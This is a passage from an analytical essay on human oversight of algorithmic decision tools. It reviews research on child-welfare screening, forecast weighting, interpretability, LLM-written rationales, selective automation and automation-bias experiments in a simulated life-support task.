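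Researchers have also studied whether the people and the tool together treat families more fairly. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the tool arrived. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the tool reduced disparities in screening, case opening and removals from home. Two of the three researchers were on the team that built it. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) also reports smaller racial differences, but attributes them to the tool together with the changes in policy and practice around it. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills conclude from a randomised trial with hundreds of social workers that human oversight of an algorithm can improve both efficiency and equity. These results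 are encouraging about people and the tool working together, though a good average result can still include many bad overrides.

After the fault, the county replaced the first version of the tool with a second in December 2018 (Allegheny County DHS, 2019), so everything De-Arteaga and her co-authors observed concerns the first. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services still describes the tool as part of its intake process. Oregon, by contrast, dropped a tool inspired by Allegheny's and, PBS reports, replaced it with Structured Decision Making, a risk assessment that workers complete by hand.

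### Averaging where one should adjust

Even an operator who has valuable independent information may use it badly. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) proposes one way this happens when an outcome depends on both public features, which the system and the person can use, and private features, which only the person knows. In its account, people tend to form their own forecast and then average it with the system's, giving the system about the same weight whether or not they have information the system lacks. The paper calls this naïve advice weighting.

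Suppose a shop manager has to forecast next week's demand for a product. Software that uses past sales, price and season predicts 100 units. The manager knows that a festival will take place outside the shop, but the software has no data on it. The festival will add 30 units of demand, so the best forecast is 130.

On her own, the manager would estimate 110 units, with 80 for an ordinary week and 30 more for the festival. Her figure for an ordinary week is too low because she reads past sales less well than the software. When she sees the software's estimate of 100, she splits the difference and orders 105. She ends up 25 units short, although adding her 30 for the festival to the software's 100 would have given the right order of 130.

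A simple additive version of the model makes the mistake visible. Write *f* for the software's forecast from the public features, *h* for the manager's own reading of those features, and *g* for the effect of what only she knows. Her forecast is *h* + *g*. If she gives the software a weight of *w*, her final answer is

*w* · *f* + (1 − *w*) · (*h* + *g*) = [*w* · *f* + (1 − *w*) · *h*] + (1 − *w*) · *g*

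whereas the best answer is *f* + *g*. Averaging therefore does damage twice. It mixes her weaker reading of the sales data into the software's better one, which here costs 10 units, and it shrinks the festival from 30 units to 15.

In a week without a festival, the same habit leads to a different error:

| Forecast | Week with the festival | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own | 110 | 80 |
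| Equal-weight average | 105 | 90 |
| Software plus what only the manager knows | 130 | 100 |

She stays too close to the software in the festival week, which would look like automation bias to someone who saw only that week. She strays too far from it in the ordinary week, which on its own would look like algorithm aversion. Telling her to trust the software more, or to trust it less, cannot correct both errors. In the festival week, no weighted average of 100 and 110 can reach 130. If she gives the software the same weight in both weeks, her total error is smallest when she follows it completely and ignores the festival. That error is 30 units, compared with 35 for the equal-weight average.

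The same arithmetic can also stop the manager from overriding the software when she should. If the shop has 120 units in stock and demand will be 130, the software will wrongly recommend against reordering. The manager will accept that recommendation if she estimates demand at 105.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own judgment with the algorithm's at a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. Forecasting sales in an experiment differs greatly from screening calls about children, where the final decision is yes or no and the operator's private information is a story rather than a number. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that operators who know something extra will use it well.

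### Telling people which variables the system uses

To adjust a forecast instead of averaging it with their own, the manager must know that the software has no data on the festival. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, they also steered participants away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only when their private information gave them reason to, and error fell by 34%.

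The organisation that runs the system can provide this kind of disclosure with little effort, because it is only a list of variable names, with no weights, explanations or values for the case at hand. Neither Allegheny's screeners nor Colorado's caseworkers had a complete list. The result supports a modest version of the second view, in which operators don't need to see into the system but must know what information it lacks.

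A related proposal changes the question that the person answers. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a full forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its own forecast for information it does not use. The manager would say "+30" without having to estimate sales for an ordinary week. The narrower question helps because people are inconsistent. If the manager always read the sales data the same way, software with the same data could work out that part of her forecast and subtract it, and the two questions would yield the same information. The more erratically people interpret the public data, the more the narrower question helps, although it helps less when they are erratic about the private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. However, the arrangement weakens human oversight because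 the person only supplies one more input and the software makes the forecast.

Both remedies assume that the system's inputs are correct. Imagine a child-welfare screener who finds eleven earlier reports in a family's file and knows that the tool counts earlier reports. If she departs from the score only for information the tool lacks, she will leave the score alone, because she assumes it already reflects those reports. But if a faulty query has told the tool there were zero reports, she will have disregarded the information that could have corrected the score. Allegheny's screeners were unsure what the tool counted, so they had no such reason to discount what they read.

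Telling people which facts a system lacks has not always improved their decisions, even when the system's data were sound. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023), 664 people in the United States predicted house prices with help from a statistical model. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model used only five. It lacked the number of full bathrooms, the rating of the material and finish, and the type of heating. Participants predicted prices for 12 houses in a training phase, learning the true price after each, and then for 12 more without feedback. One group received no prompt about the missing facts. A second read about them once, at the start. A third read about them at the start and also saw them highlighted beside every house.

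People in all three groups predicted prices more accurately than the model, by an average of about $17,800 per house. This is good, though limited, evidence for the second view, because they could not see how the model worked. However, the prompts did not significantly improve their predictions. The group with constant reminders came about $20,200 closer to the true price than the model did, the group with no prompt about $17,500, and the group with a single prompt about $15,600. Among people who had spent less time browsing homes for sale, the single prompt made predictions worse. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it led them to adjust without knowing by how much.

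The reminders did change how people worked. Without them, the more experienced participants tended to set the model aside and judge the house themselves. One of them, who knew the model lacked some facts, wrote that its predictions "did not help my own predictions at all". With constant reminders, the experienced group relied more on combining the model's figure with the missing facts, and several said they started from the model's price and adjusted it up or down.

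This did not help, although a list of features cut errors by a quarter in the demand experiment. A possible reason is that, as Holstein and colleagues point out, participants in every group learned to use the two informative facts on their own. They had only eight facts to look at, and they saw the true price after every training prediction. Screeners work with hundreds of data elements, and the outcome their tool predicts may be two years away. They would have much more to gain from being told what the tool lacks, but much less chance to learn how far to adjust for it.

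The type of heating shows why the size of the adjustment is hard to judge. By itself, it was among the best predictors of price, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by less than one percentage point because the model already used correlated facts. A person who knew heating mattered and learned that the model ignored it could easily have adjusted the price too much. Less-experienced participants who had read a prompt did try to use the heating type during training, but stopped once feedback showed that it helped little.

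### Radiologists and judges

Professionals have the same difficulty with overlapping information. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz compared radiologists who had AI assistance with an ideal reasoner who combines all the evidence correctly. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), they report that the radiologists fell well short of the gains available to them because they gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the correlation between the two.

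Ignoring the correlation can make a radiologist far too sure. Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain disease, and that a shadow on the scan multiplies the odds of disease by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. The AI has detected the shadow and reports 31%. The radiologist sees the same shadow, takes it for separate evidence and multiplies the odds by four again. This gives 16:9, or 64%, although she has no new evidence. She needed a fact that the AI's estimate did not already reflect, such as something in the patient's history.

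Agarwal and his co-authors argue that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This conclusion counts against the second view. Independent information would still help decide who gets each case, but nobody would use it to override the AI.

The evidence on judges suggests that their corrections depend on more than information. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a Maryland study in which people had made mistakes when preparing sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient. A judge's knowledge of a case seems unlikely to expose only one kind of mistake, but a preference about which way to err would explain the difference. Such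 a preference might also explain why Allegheny's screeners corrected low scores more readily than high ones.

Overrides can also carry a judge's prejudices into the outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score for each defendant. The judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, judges in whiter counties followed the scores more, and the racial gap in detention grew. In any single case, a judge may have departed from a low score because of something troubling learned in court that the score leaves out. But such information would have to be distributed very unevenly by race to explain the pattern.

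Comparing overrides with later outcomes would help settle the matter, but the outcomes are known for only one kind of override. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high-risk score, the court learns whether he returns for trial, but nobody learns whether a defendant detained despite a low-risk score would have returned. Holstein and colleagues describe the same gap in child welfare, where the result of an investigation exists only if a screener ordered one.

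## The case that showing operators more will not make oversight work

Both arguments so far assume that an operator with useful information will use it well. Sceptics doubt this, and the findings on radiologists and judges give them some support. They see the operator's judgment as the weak point, and argue that a fuller display makes someone appear to be in control of the decision without improving that judgment.

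### Green's critique

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on how public bodies should use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful", but together they suggest that the operator must be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice. Green argues that each of these three requirements either fails to improve decisions or is extremely hard to meet.

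Operators in high-stakes settings such as the courts can usually override a tool's recommendations already, but they are poor at judging which ones to override. Green cites studies in which people discounted accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice, and others in which American judges often detained defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Police officers in London, who were free to reject the matches from a live facial recognition system, judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

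Understanding the system has not reliably helped either. In the studies Green cites, explanations did not improve people's use of predictions. Some led people to trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

Operators may not weigh all the information they are shown, because automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. An algorithm can also change how people decide even when they do not defer to it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. People tend not to notice this shift, so a judge who tries to consider everything may still overweight whatever the score measures.

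Green doubts that better training and design could fully solve these problems, because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. In his view, judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one. His argument is persuasive about forecasts but less so about faulty inputs. A screener who sees that the tool has counted zero earlier reports for a family with eleven can spot the mistake without being good at predicting foster care.

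Green also argues that oversight policies make bad algorithms acceptable. Allegheny County, for example, argued that its tool would have few unintended harms because workers were willing to use their own discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because the scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show judges the scores if they may not change any. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

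Green wants agencies to assume that human oversight of algorithms will fail unless they have evidence that people can do it. He does not claim that people can never oversee algorithms. He considers the limits of what better design could achieve an open empirical question, and he acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners overrode many errors.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

Green's case against transparency rests partly on *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants predicted apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression, a model that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of each feature.

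In the first experiment, 1,250 participants saw eight features of every apartment, including its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Four groups had a model, and only its presentation differed between them. The model used either two of the features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. It was either a black box or "clear", with the dollar amount for each feature on the screen. A fifth group had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each, and then priced twelve more without feedback. For each of these twelve, people with a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then gave their own price.

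The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Both apartments had one bedroom. One had two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had three, so the model added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that hardly anyone in a one-bedroom apartment would need.

People with the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though following it would have made them more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people with a clear model stayed closer to its inflated price than people with a black box (p = 0.003). The same thing happened when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.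 On the two-bathroom apartment, the clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, but the clear groups' prices were less accurate.

The researchers looked for the reason in the next two experiments. In the third, about 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before learning that there was a model, and the clear model did no detectable harm. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a red message on the unusual apartments pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The clear model again made people worse at correcting the price when there was no message. People who saw the message corrected more, and the difference between clear and black-box models was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors conclude that the model's details probably overloaded people, who then overlooked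 what was strange about the apartment.

This experiment is good evidence against showing laypeople a model's internals by default, but poor evidence against showing operators the inputs, because every participant could see the one bedroom and three bathrooms on screen. The red message also added to the display, and it helped because it directed people to the decisive facts. The experiment does count against relying on a list of variables alone, since people with the clear two-feature model could see that it ignored bedrooms and still corrected it less.

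The researchers themselves used the model's transparency, reading its coefficients to work out which apartments it would overprice. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Someone with time to study a model can apparently use details that distract a person who is pricing one apartment after another.

### Written rationales at an innovation challenge

Large language models can justify a recommendation in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a list of coefficients. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on the effect of such justifications, in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners, and the innovations as real entries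 to a 2024 health equity challenge run with MIT Solve. One group worked without AI, another saw only the AI's recommendations, and a third saw the recommendations with written rationales.

Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when rejecting an entry. Those who saw only the recommendations and those who also saw rationales both made better decisions than the unaided group. The rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions further. Screeners agreed more when the rationales were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, although neither quality makes a recommendation correct.

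A later version of the study reports worse results for rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations alone improved decision quality, while those with rationales did not. Evaluators who read a rationale were particularly likely to follow a recommendation to reject an entry, so they rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The panel is an imperfect benchmark because nobody yet knows which innovations will succeed, and an evaluator who backs an unusual idea against the panel may turn out to be right.

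Careful readers may also fare better. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that closer engagement with the AI's "fail" recommendations on objective criteria was associated with more overrides, especially when the AI gave a rationale. People who engage more closely may differ in other ways, so this does not show that the rationale caused the overrides.

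Sceptics argue that people read the rationale instead of the evidence. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) is consistent with this. Explanations drew participants' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge, although acceptance rates did not change significantly. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), how closely people attend to an explanation depends on how surprising it is. An unsurprising rationale for a wrong recommendation could therefore easily go unexamined.

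### Explaining an output and showing the data behind it

Supporters of access can reply that these experiments tested the wrong kind of disclosure, since even a perfect explanation of an output does not reveal a missing or faulty input. If the hospital's dosing software explained that it recommends a standard dose because the patient's kidneys work normally, the pharmacist would still not know that the kidney test was a year old. Displaying the test date would reveal this, even without an explanation.

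In both the apartment and innovation studies, researchers added an explanation to evidence people already had, so the studies did not test what happens when a hidden input becomes visible. But the apartment experiments, like the heart-sound experiment, do show that access alone is not enough.

Explanations can also help when they contain something the person does not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments with text. All three kinds of explanation improved participants' decisions when the task was to detect deceptive writing. For judging the sentiment of a text, the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already tell, and they did not help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations made decisions fairer in an online study of parole decisions. However, the study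 used simulated recommendations and explanations, which the paper acknowledges limits how far the result applies to real systems.

### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

If people are bad at combining their judgment with an AI's, an organisation can stop asking them to. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) proposes a way to decide which cases to automate and which to give to a person. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology study.

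For each case, the AI gives a probability *x* that the answer is "true". Anyone who simply follows it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If the AI puts a statement at 95%, calling it true will be right 95% of the time, and if it puts a statement at 10%, calling it false will be right 90% of the time. Now let *V*(*x*) be the share of cases that people classify correctly after they see *x*. The organisation should automate a case when

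*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and otherwise give it to a person. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its answer when she had nothing to add. Real people can do worse, by overruling a sound 95% on the strength of a hunch.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants saw a statement, the probability that it was true according to GPT-4o, a link to a Google search on the subject, and a slider for their own estimate. In the first stage, each participant judged 30 statements, which allowed the researchers to estimate *V*(*x*) and predict how well different arrangements would work. In the second stage, each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements:

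| Statements on which the AI was confident | Other statements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI decided | Person decided and saw the AI's probability | Most accurate |
| AI decided | Person decided without AI help | Statistically indistinguishable from the most accurate |
| Person decided and saw the AI's probability | The same | Most accurate when people decided every case |
| Person decided and saw one of three levels of probability | The same | Statistically indistinguishable from showing the exact probability |
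| Person decided without AI help | The same | Significantly worse than showing the probability |

When the probability the AI gave was close to 0 or 1, people who saw it did worse than the AI alone. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out themselves, and hardly at all to distrust of the AI. People also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on the quality of their information.

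People did improve accuracy on the statements the AI was unsure about, but seeing its probability barely helped them, perhaps because a figure like 55% carries so little information. Dividing the cases between the AI and people therefore achieved nearly all the benefit that collaboration could. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy for all five arrangements, which is a demanding test for a theory of how people use advice.

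The result supports the sceptics less than it may seem to. When people had to decide every case, as the law or public opinion may require, seeing the AI's probability, *x*, made them significantly more accurate. The people who judged the uncertain statements could also search the web for evidence. If they had known only *x*, they could not have been right more often than max(*x*, 1 − *x*), and there would have been no reason to give them any cases. Selective automation reduces the number of cases that need an informed operator, but the remaining cases still need one.

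That number may also be falling. Agarwal and his co-authors used their estimates of human performance to calculate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. The best arrangement would still give people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

### Confident despite a missing input

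The method requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that 95% of the statements the AI rates as 95% likely are true. The researchers regard this as a fairly weak requirement, because an organisation can correct the AI's probabilities if it has a record of past ones and the true answers. But probabilities that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong for the cases with a hidden problem.

Suppose the dosing software attaches 95% confidence to 1,000 recommendations, and 950 of them are right. The confidence figure is then accurate for the group as a whole. Fifty of the patients, however, have out-of-date kidney tests:

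| Patients | Recommendations at 95% confidence | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date kidney test | 950 | 930 | 98% |
| Out-of-date kidney test | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A hospital that automates every recommendation at this confidence level will give 30 wrong doses to the 50 patients with old test results. The confidence score does not distinguish these patients from the rest because the software treats old results as current. A pharmacist who could see the test dates would know which 50 to examine.

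Correcting the scale also takes time. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate when the data shift slowly. But a broken database query, like those that caused Allegheny's false zeros, can change the inputs overnight, and the outcomes that would reveal the damage may not be known for two years.

An organisation could reduce this risk by routing cases according to their inputs as well as their confidence scores. The hospital might send the pharmacist every patient whose kidney test is more than a month old, however high the score. Allegheny did something similar when its tool withheld the score because it lacked information. But such a rule works only if the software can detect missing information, and a record containing a false zero looks complete.

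### Looking at many cases together

No operator sees an automated case before the decision takes effect, so someone has to look for errors afterwards. That is the job of developers and analysts, who provide systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues add a separate layer for compliance officers, who might, for example, use patients' reports to make a hospital retrain a model.

Aggregate data can reveal a fault that would look like chance to any single operator. Suppose 20% of the families in a county's referrals normally have no earlier reports, and a faulty query makes the tool show zero earlier reports for 30%. A screener who can see this count and handles ten referrals a day will now see an average of three zeros a day instead of two. She would see three or more on about one normal day in three, so she has little reason to be suspicious. An analyst with 1,000 referrals will find about 300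 zeros instead of 200, which is roughly eight standard deviations above the usual number and would almost never happen by chance.

The same applies to drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and to unfairness between groups. One decision to investigate a Black family may be reasonable given what the screener knows, but only comparing many similar families can show whether the county treats Black families differently. Operators' behaviour also needs this kind of scrutiny, and Green suggests that agencies track overrides to check for racial disparities.

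Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would begin before an agency adopts a tool. The agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show by experiment that people can oversee it. He suggests testing laypeople first, because such studies are quick, and then the practitioners who will use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case before the tool goes into use. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. These requirements would put responsibility on the officials who choose the system and make it harder for them to blame the operator when it fails.

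Analysts miss things too. They see what is in the records but do not hear the caller. A fault that affects one family in a thousand will hardly change an average, and analysts can see a clear pattern only after the agency has made the decisions that form it.

Studying where operators disagree with the system can reveal some errors that the operators themselves don't recognise. In Allegheny, an analyst who noticed that screeners were investigating many referrals with the lowest displayed scores might have looked into those cases and found the broken queries, even if no screener had realised that a score was wrong. But the pattern existed only because the screeners also had information from the call and the county's records. If they had known only the score, their decisions would have followed the false zeros, and the analyst would have had no disagreement to investigate.

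## Whether operators check the inputs when they can

People in the heart-sound experiment could replay every recording, and people in the apartment experiments had every feature on screen, yet many of them still followed bad advice. They may have ignored the evidence, or examined it and drawn the wrong conclusion. If operators routinely ignore the decisive inputs, the sceptics are right that showing them more will achieve little. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a record of what each operator looked at before deciding. Psychologists in Berlin have collected such records in a series of experiments.

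### A simulated life-support system

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the Berlin task, AutoCAMS, which simulates the life-support system of a space capsule. Five subsystems control oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and normally run by themselves. When something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open, a master alarm comes on. The operator has to identify the fault and order the right repair from a menu. A repair takes 60 seconds. If she has ordered the wrong one, the alarm stays red, and she has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand.

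An automated aid offers a diagnosis with the alarm. The operator can accept it or test it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the recent past. These are hidden by default, and she has to click on a tank or meter to see its reading for ten seconds. The software logs every click, so the researchers know which readings she opened.

The researchers also know which readings she needed, because each fault has its own symptoms. Confirming a diagnosis takes two to four readings or, for the hardest faults, two readings and two test interventions in the system. The researchers measure verification as the share of these steps that an operator completes before ordering a repair. If a diagnosis takes four readings to confirm and she opens three of them, she scores 75%.

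She must also divide her attention between this work and two other tasks, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears about twice a minute. Participants train for several hours beforehand. The researchers tell them that the aid is highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

AutoCAMS operators can therefore open the decisive inputs with a click, much as Allegheny's screeners could look up the county's records. The main difference is that AutoCAMS operators have learned exactly which readings would reveal a mistake.

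### How many people followed a false diagnosis

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published an experiment in which a diagnostic aid gave 24 participants a run of correct diagnoses and then a false one, which the readings contradicted. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the participants, or about five people, followed the false diagnosis. Most of those who did had not checked it properly, and participants who had never seen the aid fail checked less thoroughly.

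*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a companion study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, also tested what happens when the aid fails to raise an alarm. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. The 100-minute main session contained 14 faults. The aid handled 11 correctly, gave no alarm for two, and misdiagnosed the last.

In this study, 74% of participants followed the false diagnosis. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, participants had opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings. Those who later caught the false diagnosis had opened 89%, and those who followed it had opened 49%, so how much people checked while the aid was right predicted whether they would catch its error.

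In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues tested 56 engineering students. Fourteen worked without an aid. The other 42 used one of three versions of the aid. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis. The aid gave a false diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed it, with no significant difference between the versions. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

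Yet while the aid was right, the people using it completed 93.5% of the necessary checks. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% in the companion study, which covered all relevant readings, not just the necessary ones. Over time, participants opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, and kept opening the necessary ones. A fall in total checks can therefore mean that operators have learned which readings they need.

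Participants checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the checking steps for faults that needed two readings, 93.1% for faults that needed three or four, and 91.1% for faults that also needed test interventions. The drop for the hardest faults was largest among people whose aid carried out the repair. They mostly opened the readings but skipped the interventions. Similarly, a pharmacist might look at a test date on her screen every time but rarely call the laboratory.

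The aid was still worth having. Without an aid, people diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly. With one, they were right almost every time the aid was right, and 57% of the time when it was wrong. If a share *q* of the aid's diagnoses is false, a rough estimate is that people with an aid will be right in about 1 − 0.43*q* of cases, which is better than 91% as long as *q* is below about 21%.

If the interface had not offered the readings, operators would have had little choice but to accept every diagnosis, and would have been right in 1 − *q* of cases. They would then have done better than unaided operators, who still had the readings, only if fewer than 9% of the aid's diagnoses were false. Access to the readings therefore more than doubled the highest error rate at which the aid was worth using, even though more than four in ten operators failed to catch the false diagnosis. This estimate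 assumes that every fault is equally serious and that operators catch later false diagnoses as often as the first.

### Not looking, not taking it in, and not believing it

In the 56-person experiment, many of those who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 engineering students, to find out why. All the students used the version of the aid that carried out repairs. The simulation stopped as soon as they accepted or rejected the final, false diagnosis, and they then answered questions about what they had checked and what the readings had shown.

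Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment, distinguish three ways in which an operator can come to follow a false diagnosis:

- She does not open all the readings she needs.
- She opens them all but cannot report what they showed.
- She opens them all, can report that they contradict the aid, and follows it anyway.

The click logs separate the people who had not opened everything from those who had:

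| Experiment | Followed the false diagnosis | Had not opened everything they needed | Had opened everything they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues, 23 participants | 17 | about 80% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, 42 participants with an aid | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, 88 participants | 11 | 6 | 5 |

When questioned, four of the last five people could not correctly recall what they had looked at. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. Only the fifth had seen all the contradictory information and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall everything they had checked.

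Those three may have read the meter correctly and later misremembered it to fit their decision, since the false diagnosis would have led them to expect a normal nitrogen flow. But the 56-person experiment measured how long people spent on each reading as they checked. People who caught the false diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something looked odd, while people who followed it spent the same time as usual. The second group seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

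To catch an error from the readings, an operator has to open them, notice that they contradict the recommendation, and act on the contradiction. The share of errors she catches this way is therefore roughly the product of three rates. If she opens the readings for 90% of wrong recommendations, notices the contradiction in 80% of those cases, and acts on 95% of the contradictions she notices, she will catch about 68% of the errors (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95). If her employer requires her to open the readings every time and nothing else changes, she will catch 76%. If the display instead ensures that she notices every contradiction when she opens the readings, she will catch about 86%.

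If the interface removes the readings, the first rate falls to zero for everyone, including the most careful operators. In the 88-person experiment, 77 people rejected the false diagnosis. Without the readings, they could not have learned it was wrong until the repair failed and the alarm stayed red. Most decisions have no such alarm, so a screener who wrongly closes a report may never find out.

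Restoring the readings would let operators check them again, but would not by itself make anyone attentive. A display could help by showing what the diagnosis predicts beside the meter reading, such as "expected flow: normal; measured flow: low". The Berlin experiments did not test such a display, but it would work much like the red message that helped people in the apartment experiment.

The click logs also show a weakness in audits of human oversight. In the 56-person experiment, 11 people opened everything and still followed the aid. Judged by the log alone, they had checked perfectly. Similarly, if a hospital required its pharmacist to open each patient's kidney result before approving a dose, the log would show that she opened it but not whether she noticed the date. The hospital would have to plant an out-of-date result to test that.

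### Weak and strong automation bias

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical paper that draws on such experiments, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak from strong automation bias. An operator shows weak bias when she follows an automated cue without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it, and strong bias when she follows the cue even though she has attended to such evidence. They regard weak bias as plausibly a form of negligence. In strong bias, the operator defers to the system as if it had more authority than her own judgment. They argue that she thereby gives up some of her autonomy and fails in her duty to exercise judgment when the stakes are high.

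Both kinds of bias require accessible evidence, as automation bias does for De-Arteaga and colleagues. Jovchevski and colleagues define accessibility fairly strictly. An operator with the expertise her role demands must be able to recognise, if she reasons as well as she can, that the evidence contradicts the cue. Even if the evidence exists somewhere in the organisation, she does not have access to it if obtaining it would take unreasonable time or effort. A pharmacist who approves a dose based on an old kidney test, with no practical way of finding the test's date, therefore shows neither kind of bias.

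The AutoCAMS participants who looked at the evidence without taking it in do not fit this distinction well. They consulted the evidence, so they were not simply neglecting to verify, but they did not knowingly override it either. Jovchevski and colleagues allow that attending to evidence can mean no more than registering it, and these participants apparently did not register it. It is also less clear that they were negligent, because they carried out every step their training required and probably could not notice that their attention had failed.

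Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that strong automation bias may hardly exist. The objection is that an operator who drops her own judgment in favour of a usually reliable system may lack confidence in herself, in which case her deference could be rational. They reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, however confident the operator is in herself. In their example, a loan officer hesitantly judges an applicant with irregular but legitimate income to be creditworthy, but an AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with this kind of income, yet he defers to it because it has usually been accurate. They argue that he was biased, even though he was unsure of his own judgment, because he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

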